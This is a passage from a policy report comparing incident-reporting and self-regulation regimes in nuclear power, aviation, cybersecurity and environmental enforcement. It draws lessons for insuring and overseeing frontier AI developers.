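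Fear for the industry's reputation can also discourage openness. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, evidence of poor practice at both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did. Staff may speak more freely to inspectors who keep their findings and ratings confidential, but people who live near a plant then cannot find out how it scored.

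### How insurance makes membership close to compulsory

INPO membership is nominally voluntary, but an owner that left would lose its insurance and then be in breach of NRC rules. Under a rule added after Three Mile Island, the NRC requires every owner to have at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to stabilise and decontaminate the reactor after an accident. The only company that sells this cover is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its customers, and it sells policies only to INPO members.

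NEIL also uses INPO's inspections in deciding whom to insure and at what price, so a badly run plant can expect to pay more. A premium that rises after a bad inspection gives members a reason to comply, which a service that every member enjoys equally does not. The increase works like a small fine that the plant's owner pays even if no accident has happened. Because the owners share NEIL's losses and any surplus, they have good reason to want strict inspections.

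This still depends on inspectors noticing the problem. A company that can hide a fault from INPO will get the same good rating and low premium as a company without one.

### The safety record, and Davis-Besse

American plants have become much more reliable since INPO began work. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The country's reactors produced under 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. Trout considers the industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation, and Rees reached a similar view.

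It is impossible to say how much of this INPO achieved, because every company with a nuclear plant joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning in the same years. Many states later opened their electricity markets to competition, which made each day of lost output more expensive for a plant's owner. Specialist companies bought plants from utilities that had run only one or two, and some of the worst performers closed. Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a plant can run without interruption while a serious fault develops.

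This happened at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. In March 2002, workers found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from a leak had eaten through more than six inches of steel over several years, until only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the cooling water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost water quickly and relied on its emergency systems.

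Teams from both INPO and the NRC had visited Davis-Besse while the corrosion was spreading. In late 2001 the NRC wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner, FirstEnergy, argued for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made that decision largely out of concern about the cost to the company. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and agreed to pay $28 million.

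Davis-Besse had a licence, peer inspections, a mutual insurer that took an interest in its ratings, and an owner with billions of dollars at stake. None of this led the owner, FirstEnergy, to inspect the lid properly, probably because its managers did not believe that the damage was there. The plant was then out of service for two years, which cost the company far more than the $28 million. Larger penalties do little to deter a company that underestimates the danger. Better inspection would have helped, and so would a regulator more willing to insist on an early shutdown.

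### Would insurance make frontier developers more careful?

Trout uses the nuclear case to ask when insurance makes an industry safer. He works for a company that insures AI products, although it did not fund the paper. Insurance creates moral hazard, so it improves safety only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that the cover encourages. That is possible only where firms take too little care to begin with, and it then depends on who the insurer is and what it insures. The paper's main conditions, and its findings on frontier developers as of December 2025, are these:

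| Condition | Do frontier developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Without insurance, firms take too little care | Yes for rare catastrophes, much less so for faults that customers notice |
| The policyholders are few and large, so close inspection is worth the cost | Yes |
| The insurer stands to lose a great deal from one accident | No, because current policies exclude or tightly limit catastrophes |
| The law makes clear who is liable, preferably without proof of negligence | No, there is almost no case law |
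| The insurer is a specialist, ideally a mutual | No such insurer covers these catastrophes |
| The insurer can estimate the risk | Only crudely, because the technology changes fast and there is little record of losses |

The case that developers take too little care rests mainly on competition. Developers have a commercial reason to fix ordinary faults, because more reliable models win customers. Preventing a catastrophe that may never happen brings very little commercial benefit, and rivals can copy much of the research. Trout also cites reports of rushed safety tests, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey is weak evidence because it measured opinions about priorities rather than how much care companies take.

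He had previously argued that the main problem was developers' inability to pay for a catastrophe, but changed his mind after examining their finances. He considered whether they could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, while several start-ups probably could not. His figures, from mid-2025, are out of date. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, but Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. This growth strengthens his conclusion, at least for the largest start-ups.

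The condition about liability law matters because an insurer can cut its losses either by making its customers safer or by helping them avoid blame. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who helped bury damaging information after a breach. Where courts judge negligence by the industry's usual practice, an insurer with no competitors may prefer that practice to stay lax. Reactor owners have to waive most of their defences after a severe release, so their insurers have less to gain from helping them avoid blame.

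Trout proposes requiring only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, and only for named catastrophes. The cover would be at least $2 billion and could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Developers could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. An insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe has a stronger reason to look hard for problems than an auditor the developer has chosen.

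Insurers would not offer this cover willingly. Based on conversations in the industry, Trout expects that a few might sell policies of several hundred million dollars for 6 to 10 per cent of the limit a year, or $18 million to $30 million a year for a $300 million policy. He expects no offers much above $500 million. Governments would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL, and threaten to make insurance companies form a pool like American Nuclear Insurers if they refused.

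He prefers the mutual partly because American Nuclear Insurers covered Three Mile Island before the accident, while the stricter system came with NEIL. This evidence is weak, since the accident and the NRC's new rules changed the industry at the same time. Other industries offer better evidence, because most well-known successes of insurers as private regulators involve mutuals.

Competition between developers is a further difficulty. When INPO began, most American utilities had a local monopoly, so they lost no customers by lending engineers to one another or sharing what they had learned from a fault. Frontier developers compete directly for customers and staff, and much of what an inspector would need to see is a trade secret. Trout expects that a government-backed mutual insurer could protect developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety, but they would still have to let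 an insurer that their rivals partly own examine their unreleased models.

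## Aviation: protection from penalties for those who report mistakes

A warning much like the one that never reached Three Mile Island failed to spread through American aviation in 1974. That October, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told United's new internal reporting programme that the chart was ambiguous. United warned its other pilots and notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, but nobody had a reliable way to spread the warning to other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) traces the national reporting system back to this crash.

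### Why NASA collects the reports

The FAA announced a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975. But the FAA can also punish violations by fining pilots or suspending the certificates they need to fly, so a pilot who reported a mistake to the agency would be giving it evidence it could use against them.

In August 1975 the FAA therefore agreed that NASA, which does aviation research as well as space flight, would receive and analyse the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current terms, explains that using NASA would protect people's anonymity and so bring in more information. NASA had no power over anyone's licence. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA paid for it and granted the legal protection. NASA bars its ASRS analysts from holding continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

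### What happens to a report

Suppose an airline pilot mishears a controller and descends below the assigned altitude. The pilot reports the event on an online or paper form, with a name and contact details on a strip at the top. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days, and one may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then returns the date-stamped strip as proof of filing, deletes anything that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original. It combines reports of the same event into one record. NASA sorts every report into broad categories, but analyses only some in detail and puts those in a public database.

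When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA sends an anonymised alert to the organisation responsible. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge a painted X on the pavement and move it closer to the runway edge, so that crews would not mistake the area for a taxiway. After another, the FAA arranged to correct charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern.

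NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. Billings, a NASA scientist, reported that NASA sent 130 alerts in the system's first quarter and received replies to 108. Action was under way on 70 of the 130.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. Some of this growth came from airlines forwarding copies of reports their staff had already filed internally, so not all of it reflects a greater willingness to report. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026, or about one alert for every 280 reports.

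### What the FAA waives

The FAA offers two protections. First, it promises not to seek the identity of anyone who files, and not to use the report, or information derived from it, in enforcement. The second protection matters when the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, for example from radar. It may still make a formal finding that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

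- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot lacked the necessary qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation, in an earlier enforcement action, during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

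A pilot can file any number of reports. But even when the penalty is waived, the finding of violation stands, and because of it the pilot cannot get another waiver for five years.

Reports of crimes and accidents get neither confidentiality nor a waiver of penalties. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA, all with the names attached. A report of a deliberate violation that is neither a crime nor an accident stays confidential, but the violation doesn't qualify for a waiver. Some unintended violations don't qualify either. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which the NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals, agreed that a pilot's conduct was not deliberate but still refused to treat it as inadvertent.

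These limits preserve most of the deterrent. The threat of a penalty can make pilots more careful, but it prevents deliberate breaches more effectively than slips, and deliberate breaches are still penalised. The arrangement is more generous than the discount that Kaplow and Shavell analysed, because the pilot pays no penalty and reports the mistake to an agency that cannot punish anyone.

The waiver helps most when a pilot suspects the FAA already knows about the mistake. A pilot whose mistake left no trace has little to fear from reporting it, but also little to gain apart from helping others. The reports therefore probably overrepresent mistakes that someone else could have noticed.

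### Reporting to the airline

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees of participating airlines report to their employer and the FAA rather than to NASA. The employer can therefore act on a problem directly, but employees have to trust it not to punish them. According to the law firm Adams and Reese, the strongest protection covers events the company would not have known about without the report. If the company learns of the event independently, it can follow its usual disciplinary process, unless it has agreed otherwise with the union.

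The Transportation Department's inspector general once called the programme "a missed opportunity", according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. The FAA had not made clear which incidents the programme excluded, leaving room for abuse, and had no central database for finding trends across airlines.

Air traffic controllers' reporting provides some evidence that protection encourages people to report. Their share of ASRS reports rose from about 1 per cent before they had a similar programme of their own to about 10 per cent in 2010 and 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. ASRS officials also found the new reports more candid and detailed. However, the programme sent NASA copies of its reports, which would have raised the controllers' share even if they had been no more willing to write to NASA themselves. In February 2026 controllers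 filed 266 of the 8,846 reports that NASA received, or 3 per cent.

Companies can also get protection. Under an older version of the FAA's guidance on voluntary disclosure, the agency would issue a letter of correction instead of a civil penalty if a company reported its own violation immediately after detecting it and met four other conditions. The case stayed closed only if the company completed an agreed repair satisfactorily. This is a closer model for an AI developer than the pilot's waiver, because the company receives the benefit and must fix the problem to keep it.

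### Pooling the airlines' data

In 2007 the FAA and the airlines began building the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS). Airlines contribute flight-recorder data and voluntary staff reports, which ASIAS combines with public records. In return they receive pooled analysis and benchmarks for comparing their own safety data with the industry's. By 2013 the inspector general saw "significant progress" in encouraging participation, according to AIN (2019), an aviation news service.

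Confidentiality made it easier for airlines to take part but limited what regulators could do with the data. The inspector general's audit, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (Guzzetti, 2013), found that the FAA's own inspectors still had limited access. The Washington Times (2013) reported that most inspectors did not use the system because they could not look at the airlines' confidential data.

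| System | Who can see the information | What the contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA sees names at first; anyone can search the anonymised database | Waiver of penalties for some inadvertent violations |
| ASAP | The airline and the FAA | Limited protection from FAA penalties and from the employer |
| ASIAS | Participants receive pooled results; FAA inspectors had limited access in 2013 | Analysis and benchmarks |

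Pilots can use the ASRS database and read its alerts and newsletters without filing a report, so these benefits can't explain why a pilot would report instead of just reading what others had reported. The waiver could explain it, because only those who file can claim it. ASIAS offers participating airlines a more exclusive benefit, although it is unclear whether an airline that withheld its own data could still obtain the pooled results. Airlines outside the system also benefit when others use those results to correct a dangerous chart or procedure.

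### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the board's analysis of what the reporting systems had already recorded.

Reports in several systems described problems that investigators later found in this accident, including helicopters flying too high and one controller handling both helicopters and aeroplanes. Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 85 ASAP reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport, about 18 a year. Radar data showed that helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of airport traffic 5.6 times a month, about 67 times a year. The two counts don't cover exactly the same events,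 but the difference suggests that many close encounters went unreported.

The information was scattered across organizations. PSA received data on cockpit collision warnings through ASIAS but did not have the FAA's radar-based measurements. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or ask the FAA for data, and its own safety system had no records of near misses in the area. Helicopter operators were often unaware that their aircraft had set off warnings in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

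The FAA, which both regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, had the most data. Its automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken the rules and classified none of the events as a near collision. After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the tower had proposed moving or closing the helicopter route, but their superiors did not adopt the idea.

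A waiver of FAA penalties does not protect controllers from managers who discourage reports, and some controllers still did not feel safe reporting. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation to the NTSB, described a fear of retaliation in the FAA's air traffic arm. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* quotes Price saying that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad".

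The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of these events, and promptly notify everyone involved in one. These changes would make data available to operators that had contributed none, which would give operators less reason to contribute but make the data more useful for safety.

### Whether reporting has made flying safer

NASA credits ASRS with contributing to important changes, including training that teaches crews to work together and challenge mistakes, the collision-warning system on airliners, and a 1981 rule that forbids non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. Cases like the one at Los Angeles, where a specific repair followed reports of a specific hazard, are stronger evidence of ASRS's effect, but they show only small improvements.

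NASA has an interest in presenting its programme favourably, but it acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Flying became much safer after 1976, but over the same period airlines adopted better simulators, more reliable engines and devices that warn crews when they are too close to the ground. Every American pilot could use ASRS, so there is no group without it for comparison. The same problem arises with INPO.

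The reports can't provide an accident or error rate because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. Changes in the number of reports can also be misleading. NASA (2021) received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, and attributed the 39 per cent fall to reduced flying during the pandemic. ACSF (2026), a safety group for charter operators, concluded that its members' ASAP reports show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed.

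Pooled data also work best for hazards that people already know to look for, which seriously limits their use in detecting new ones. A National Academies presentation described the work of ASIAS and its industry partners as invaluable for immediate safety management, but perhaps poorly suited to hazards that are rare today or not yet identified.

### Compulsory licences and accident reports

The waiver is valuable to pilots because they need a certificate to fly and the FAA can suspend it. Frontier developers need no comparable licence, so proposals to copy ASRS for AI incidents would have to offer relief from some other penalty. Airlines also need FAA certificates and must run safety management systems that identify hazards and notify others who could address them.

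The voluntary programmes do not replace compulsory reports. The FAA's circular states that filing with NASA leaves all existing reporting duties in place. Operators must notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, and Congress requires the NTSB to investigate civil aviation accidents whether or not anyone has volunteered information. Voluntary reports add many smaller mistakes and near misses that those duties would miss. The compulsory investigation of the TWA 514 crash uncovered the near miss that United's voluntary programme had recorded six weeks before the crash.

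## Cybersecurity: from voluntary threat sharing to compulsory incident reports

In cybersecurity, Congress began with voluntary reporting, whereas American aviation added it to a system that already required companies to report accidents. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, and a 2022 law will require many companies to report the attacks they suffer. The 2015 law has lapsed twice and expires again on 11 December 2026. In mid-November 2026, the White House was still reviewing the rule that would put the 2022 law's reporting requirement into effect.

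### What companies get under the 2015 act

A company that has fought off an attack often knows details that would help others, such as the internet address of the attacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 calls these details cyber threat indicators. Before the act, companies had reasons to keep them private. Customers might sue over shared data, competition authorities might object to rivals exchanging information, and whatever a company told the government might reach a journalist or a regulator.

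The act addresses each of these worries:

- Nobody can sue a company for monitoring its own network or sharing indicators, as long as it follows the act's procedures. It must, for example, remove personal information that it knows has nothing to do with the threat.
- Competitors can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law, though they still can't use the exchange to fix prices.
- Indicators sent to the government are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and a company that shares them does not waive legal privilege, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains.
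- Regulators can't use the indicators to take action against the company's lawful activities. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* lists this limit on regulatory use among the act's main safeguards.

Companies also get free access to Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a feed that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has run since 2016. A participant's software submits a threat indicator in a standard format. Automated checks look for personal information and pass doubtful cases to a human reviewer. CISA then removes the contributor's name and sends the indicator to other participants, whose software can use it to block the same attack.

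The act forbids the government to require a company to share information, or to make the company's access to indicators conditional on sharing its own. A company can therefore receive everything in the feed without contributing to it.

### The decline of the government's feed

The department's inspector general reports on the feed every two years. These figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

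| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

The totals include defensive measures as well as indicators. They are sums across the feed's separate collections, so an item in both the federal and the public collection counts twice.

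In September 2024, the inspector general published a report on 2021 and 2022, which found that participants had fallen from 304 to 135 in two years and the number of indicators had fallen by 93 per cent. According to The Record, the inspector general attributed the loss of participants partly to CISA's lack of any strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data. The inspector general also criticised CISA for missing information on the programme's cost. Much of the fall in indicators occurred because a single federal contributor stopped sharing in 2022. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that this contributor had unspecified security concerns. It had supplied about 9 million indicators, and the federal collection shrank by 99 per cent without it.

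The recovery in 2024 also depended on one contributor, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March and began to pass on data from its customers. The platform supplied 89 per cent of the public collection and 83 per cent of the federal one. Without it, the year's total would have been about 1.5 million, more than in 2023 but far less than in 2020.

A regulator that counted only indicators would therefore have seen a collapse in 2022 and a success in 2024, although each resulted from a single organisation changing its mind. Counting only participants would also mislead, since many contribute little. DHS OIG (2020) urged CISA to get participants to share more even while their number was still growing.

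### Why participants left

Weak recruitment explains why few new organisations joined, but it explains less convincingly why existing participants left, since they had already signed the terms and connected their systems. They may have left because the feed wasn't worth the trouble. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, even as it added participants.

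CISA officials told the inspector general that users could cope with the volume of indicators but struggled to pick out those that mattered to their own industry. Some security equipment can hold only a limited number, so a bank wants the ones that attackers are using against banks, but AIS had no collections for particular industries. A joint report by several inspectors general, covered in Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain*, also identified barriers to using the feed, although it judged sharing under the act adequate overall. Many commercial security products didn't fully support the feed's format. CISA introduced a new version in March 2022 and switched off the old one in May 2023, and some of the participants lost that year may never have switched.

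AIS only partly fits the earlier model, in which a sharing service loses value as members leave. The number of participants fell by a third in 2023, after the big federal contributor had left, which fits the model. But the largest fall came in 2021, when the number of participants halved, and a shortage of data can't explain that fall because the feed still carried almost 10 million indicators.

Private participants told the inspector general in interviews that AIS was useful and effective. However, only 10 of the 135 participants contacted for their views replied, and those who replied are probably the ones who use the feed most.

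Federal agencies didn't need protection from lawsuits, but many stopped taking part in AIS anyway. In a January 2016 memorandum, the White House told agencies to take an active part, with no evident penalty for those that didn't. The number taking part fell from 52 to 18 in the four years after 2020. Some agencies were reluctant to spend staff time preparing their data for outsiders, and others thought they had nothing unique to offer. Part of the decline may not matter much, since agencies can also receive the data indirectly through another CISA service.

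AIS is the most direct evidence so far on whether access to a shared information service keeps firms contributing, and it is discouraging. The service was free and came with legal protection, yet it lost 65 per cent of its participants between 2020 and 2024. Its design gave companies little reason to contribute, because they could receive information without sharing any, buy threat information from commercial suppliers, and keep the act's protections while sharing privately with one another. A better feed, open only to contributors, might have kept more of them. It would also have left some organisations without warnings they needed, which is presumably why Congress ruled it out.

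AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, which came to roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024. The cost per user is lower, because some participants are industry centres that pass information on to their own members.

### The 2015 act since its first lapse

The 2015 act expired after ten years, on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress renewed it six weeks later, on 12 November. It lapsed again at the end of January 2026 and was restored in early February, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). The February renewal ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to Brown's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September, But Then What*. In September 2026, The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reported that President Trump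 had signed a stopgap funding law that also extended cybersecurity programmes. This extended the act to 11 December 2026, which was still the expiry date given on 23 November in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the act to 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision. But in July the Senate failed to start debate on its own version, for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, as the main obstacle to a long-term renewal. Paul wants the renewal to address free-speech concerns.

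Legal protection that may expire in ten weeks is worth less to a company than protection it can plan around, such as the nuclear industry's liability cap, which now runs for 40 years. In *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine advised clients to prepare for another lapse and rethink how they share information. The retroactive renewal helped companies that had kept sharing through the gap, but they could not have counted on it at the time.

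The lapses could have shown how much companies depend on the protections. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warned that without the act, private exchange of threat information might collapse, although AIS could continue under other legal powers. CISA had also said it had no immediate plans to close the feed. Counting what companies shared before, during and after the six-week gap would fairly test the warning, but the public argument has relied on predictions and legal advice.

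### Reporting within 72 hours

Threat indicators mainly describe attackers, whereas the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires victims to report on themselves. The Act applies to 16 sectors, including energy, finance, health care, transport and information technology. Under the rule that CISA proposed in April 2024, it would cover most organisations in these sectors that are larger than a small business, and some smaller ones. CISA estimated the total at about 316,000, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). By comparison, AIS, which is voluntary, had 87 participants from outside the federal government in 2024.

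Suppose ransomware locks the patient records of a large hospital group, and at noon on Monday its staff reasonably believe that a substantial attack has occurred. The group has 72 hours, until noon on Thursday, to report the attack to CISA. If it pays the attackers at noon on Tuesday, it has 24 hours to report the payment. It must also send updates as it learns more. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that the group can skip the report to CISA if it makes a similar one to another federal agency that has a sharing agreement with CISA.

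The report has to describe the weaknesses the attackers exploited and the defences that were in place, which is just what a patient's lawyer or a regulator would like to see. The act therefore limits what others can do with it:

- Federal and state regulators can't use information obtained only from the report to take enforcement action against the hospital group. There is an exception for a regulator that lets companies meet its own reporting duty by reporting to CISA.
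- Nobody can sue the group merely for having submitted the report.
- Courts can't admit the report as evidence, and opponents can't demand it or any document written solely to prepare it.
- The report is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and sending it does not waive legal privilege.

Patients can still sue over the attack itself and obtain the group's ordinary emails, system logs and security audits. A regulator can still investigate using its own evidence. This protection is narrower than the waiver for pilots, which can cancel the penalty for the mistake itself.

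CISA can also offer the hospital group technical help, and it uses reports to spot attack campaigns and warn other likely targets. Help with recovery could be valuable to a small hospital but worth little to a bank with its own security team. CISA also helps organisations that have no duty to report, so its help is a weak reward for reporting.

### What happens to a company that stays silent

If the hospital group doesn't report the attack, CISA may still hear about it from the press or another agency, and can then ask the group for information. If CISA gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand. If the group ignores the subpoena, CISA can refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to enforce it. The court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting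 Rules*, also notes a duty to keep records of an incident for two years, which investigators could then examine.

The act sets no fine for missing the deadline. Apart from contempt, the main sanction is the loss of legal protection. If a company's answer to a subpoena suggests grounds for prosecution or regulatory action, CISA can pass it to the Justice Department or the relevant regulator, which can use it against the company. The proposed rule would go further and remove all protections from a company that answered only under subpoena, including the exemption from public disclosure, the preservation of privilege and the ban on using the report in court.

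A company that is caught can therefore lose V as well as face F, but it keeps its protection until late in the process. The act treats an answer to CISA's initial request as if the company had reported in the normal way, so a company can stay silent, wait to see whether CISA finds out, and still keep every protection by answering the request promptly. Kaplow and Shavell's discount, by contrast, goes only to offenders who confess before an examination. Ending the protection when CISA first asks would remove the advantage of waiting, but it would also punish companies that honestly misjudged whether an attack was serious enough to report.

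None of this has been tested, because the duty does not yet apply. The Department of Homeland Security had planned to issue the final rule by October 2025. By July 2026 it expected to do so in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). It missed that date too and sent the rule to the White House on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the rule was still under review on 11 November, with its final terms and start date unknown. National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, almost five years after Congress passed the act.

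Industry has pressed CISA for a narrower scope, clearer definitions and less overlap with other agencies' rules. CISA held another round of public meetings in June 2026, and Fein, Skeath and Leslie read these as a sign that CISA may change important parts of the proposal (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). For now only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, and everyone else may do so voluntarily. Voluntary reports can also be shielded from disclosure (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

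### Whether the protections encourage openness or hide failures

Companies argue that they can't share quickly if lawyers have to check every message for legal risk. In their November letter, the 35 associations told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the 2015 act provides. Business groups also say that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, would be at risk without it. These groups have an interest in less liability, but Trout's example of lawyers who helped bury damaging information suggests that companies do fear lawsuits.

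Participants left AIS while every safeguard was in force, which shows that protection alone is not enough to keep them in the program. The safeguards may still be necessary, since some of those who left may have gone on sharing through private channels that the same act protects.

The main objection to the protections is that they let a company report a failure to the government while hiding it from the people the failure harmed. In 2015 Senator Patrick Leahy tried and failed to remove the act's new exemption from freedom-of-information requests. The objection seems weak for threat indicators. The address of an attacker's server, for example, reveals little about whether the victim was careless, and publishing it would mostly help the attacker.

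The objection is stronger against the 2022 act, because its reports describe the victim's own defences. If a hospital group admitted to CISA that it had left a known flaw unrepaired for a year, the health regulator could not act on that admission alone. State laws still require companies to notify people whose personal data has been stolen, but those notices rarely explain what went wrong. An attack that disrupts a service without exposing personal data may not require a notice. The regulator would then have to find the unrepaired flaw through its own inspection.

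## Environmental and workplace rules: lower fines and fewer inspections

Under the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy, a company that finds its own violation can avoid most of the fine, but it normally has to report the violation before inspectors, campaigners or a whistleblower expose it. This is stricter than the 2022 cybersecurity law, under which a company will be able to hide an attack until CISA asks about it and still keep its legal protection. Two other federal programmes, one environmental and one for workplace safety, offered recognition and fewer inspections to sites that claimed to do better than the law required.

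### What the Audit Policy forgives

A civil penalty under federal environmental law usually has two parts. One is the economic benefit, meaning the money the company gained by breaking the law, for example by putting off the purchase of a filter. The other is the gravity-based penalty, the punishment on top, which depends on how bad the conduct was. Under EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), which revised a policy of 1995, the agency waives the whole gravity-based penalty if the company meets nine conditions:

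1. It found the violation through an audit or a system for managing compliance.
2. It was not already under a legal duty to do the monitoring that revealed the violation.
3. It told the EPA in writing within 21 days.
4. It came forward before the government or a third party had found the violation or was about to.
5. It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any harm.
6. It agreed to take steps to prevent a recurrence.
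7. It had not committed the same or a similar violation at that site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in the past five.
8. The violation did no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach a court order or settlement.
9. It cooperated with the EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the first, perhaps because an employee noticed the problem by chance, still gets 75 per cent off. The second condition concerns only how the company found the violation, so a violation that the law requires it to report can still qualify. The EPA also generally does not recommend criminal charges against the company, but the Justice Department makes the final decision, and the company's employees can still be charged. The main terms were the same when the EPA (2021) summarised them two decades later. Some proposals for auditing AI developers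 borrow their structure.

The EPA does not routinely ask for companies' audit reports, but it opposes state laws that keep those reports from investigators or give immunity to companies that report their own violations. It also publishes the settlements it reaches under the policy, including the nature of each violation, so people who live near a plant can learn what it did wrong. Patients, by contrast, will have no right to see a hospital's report to CISA.

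### Why the company has to give up its profit

A hypothetical factory installs a required filter two years late and saves $100,000 by the delay. If the EPA catches it, the factory must pay the $100,000 it saved plus a gravity-based penalty of $300,000. Leaving aside legal costs and bad publicity, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| What the company does | Penalty | Result compared with complying on time |
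|---|---|---|
| Finds the violation in an audit and reports it | $100,000 | $0 |
| Finds it by chance and reports it | $175,000 | −$75,000 |
| Keeps quiet and is caught | $400,000 | −$300,000 |
| Keeps quiet and is never caught | $0 | +$100,000 |

If the EPA waived the whole $400,000, the company could delay the filter, confess and keep the $100,000. Because the EPA waives only the punitive part, a company that confesses can at best break even. The EPA compares collecting the economic benefit to charging interest on late taxes, and says it also stops violators from undercutting competitors who paid for their filters on time. But the EPA may waive the economic benefit too if it is insignificant.

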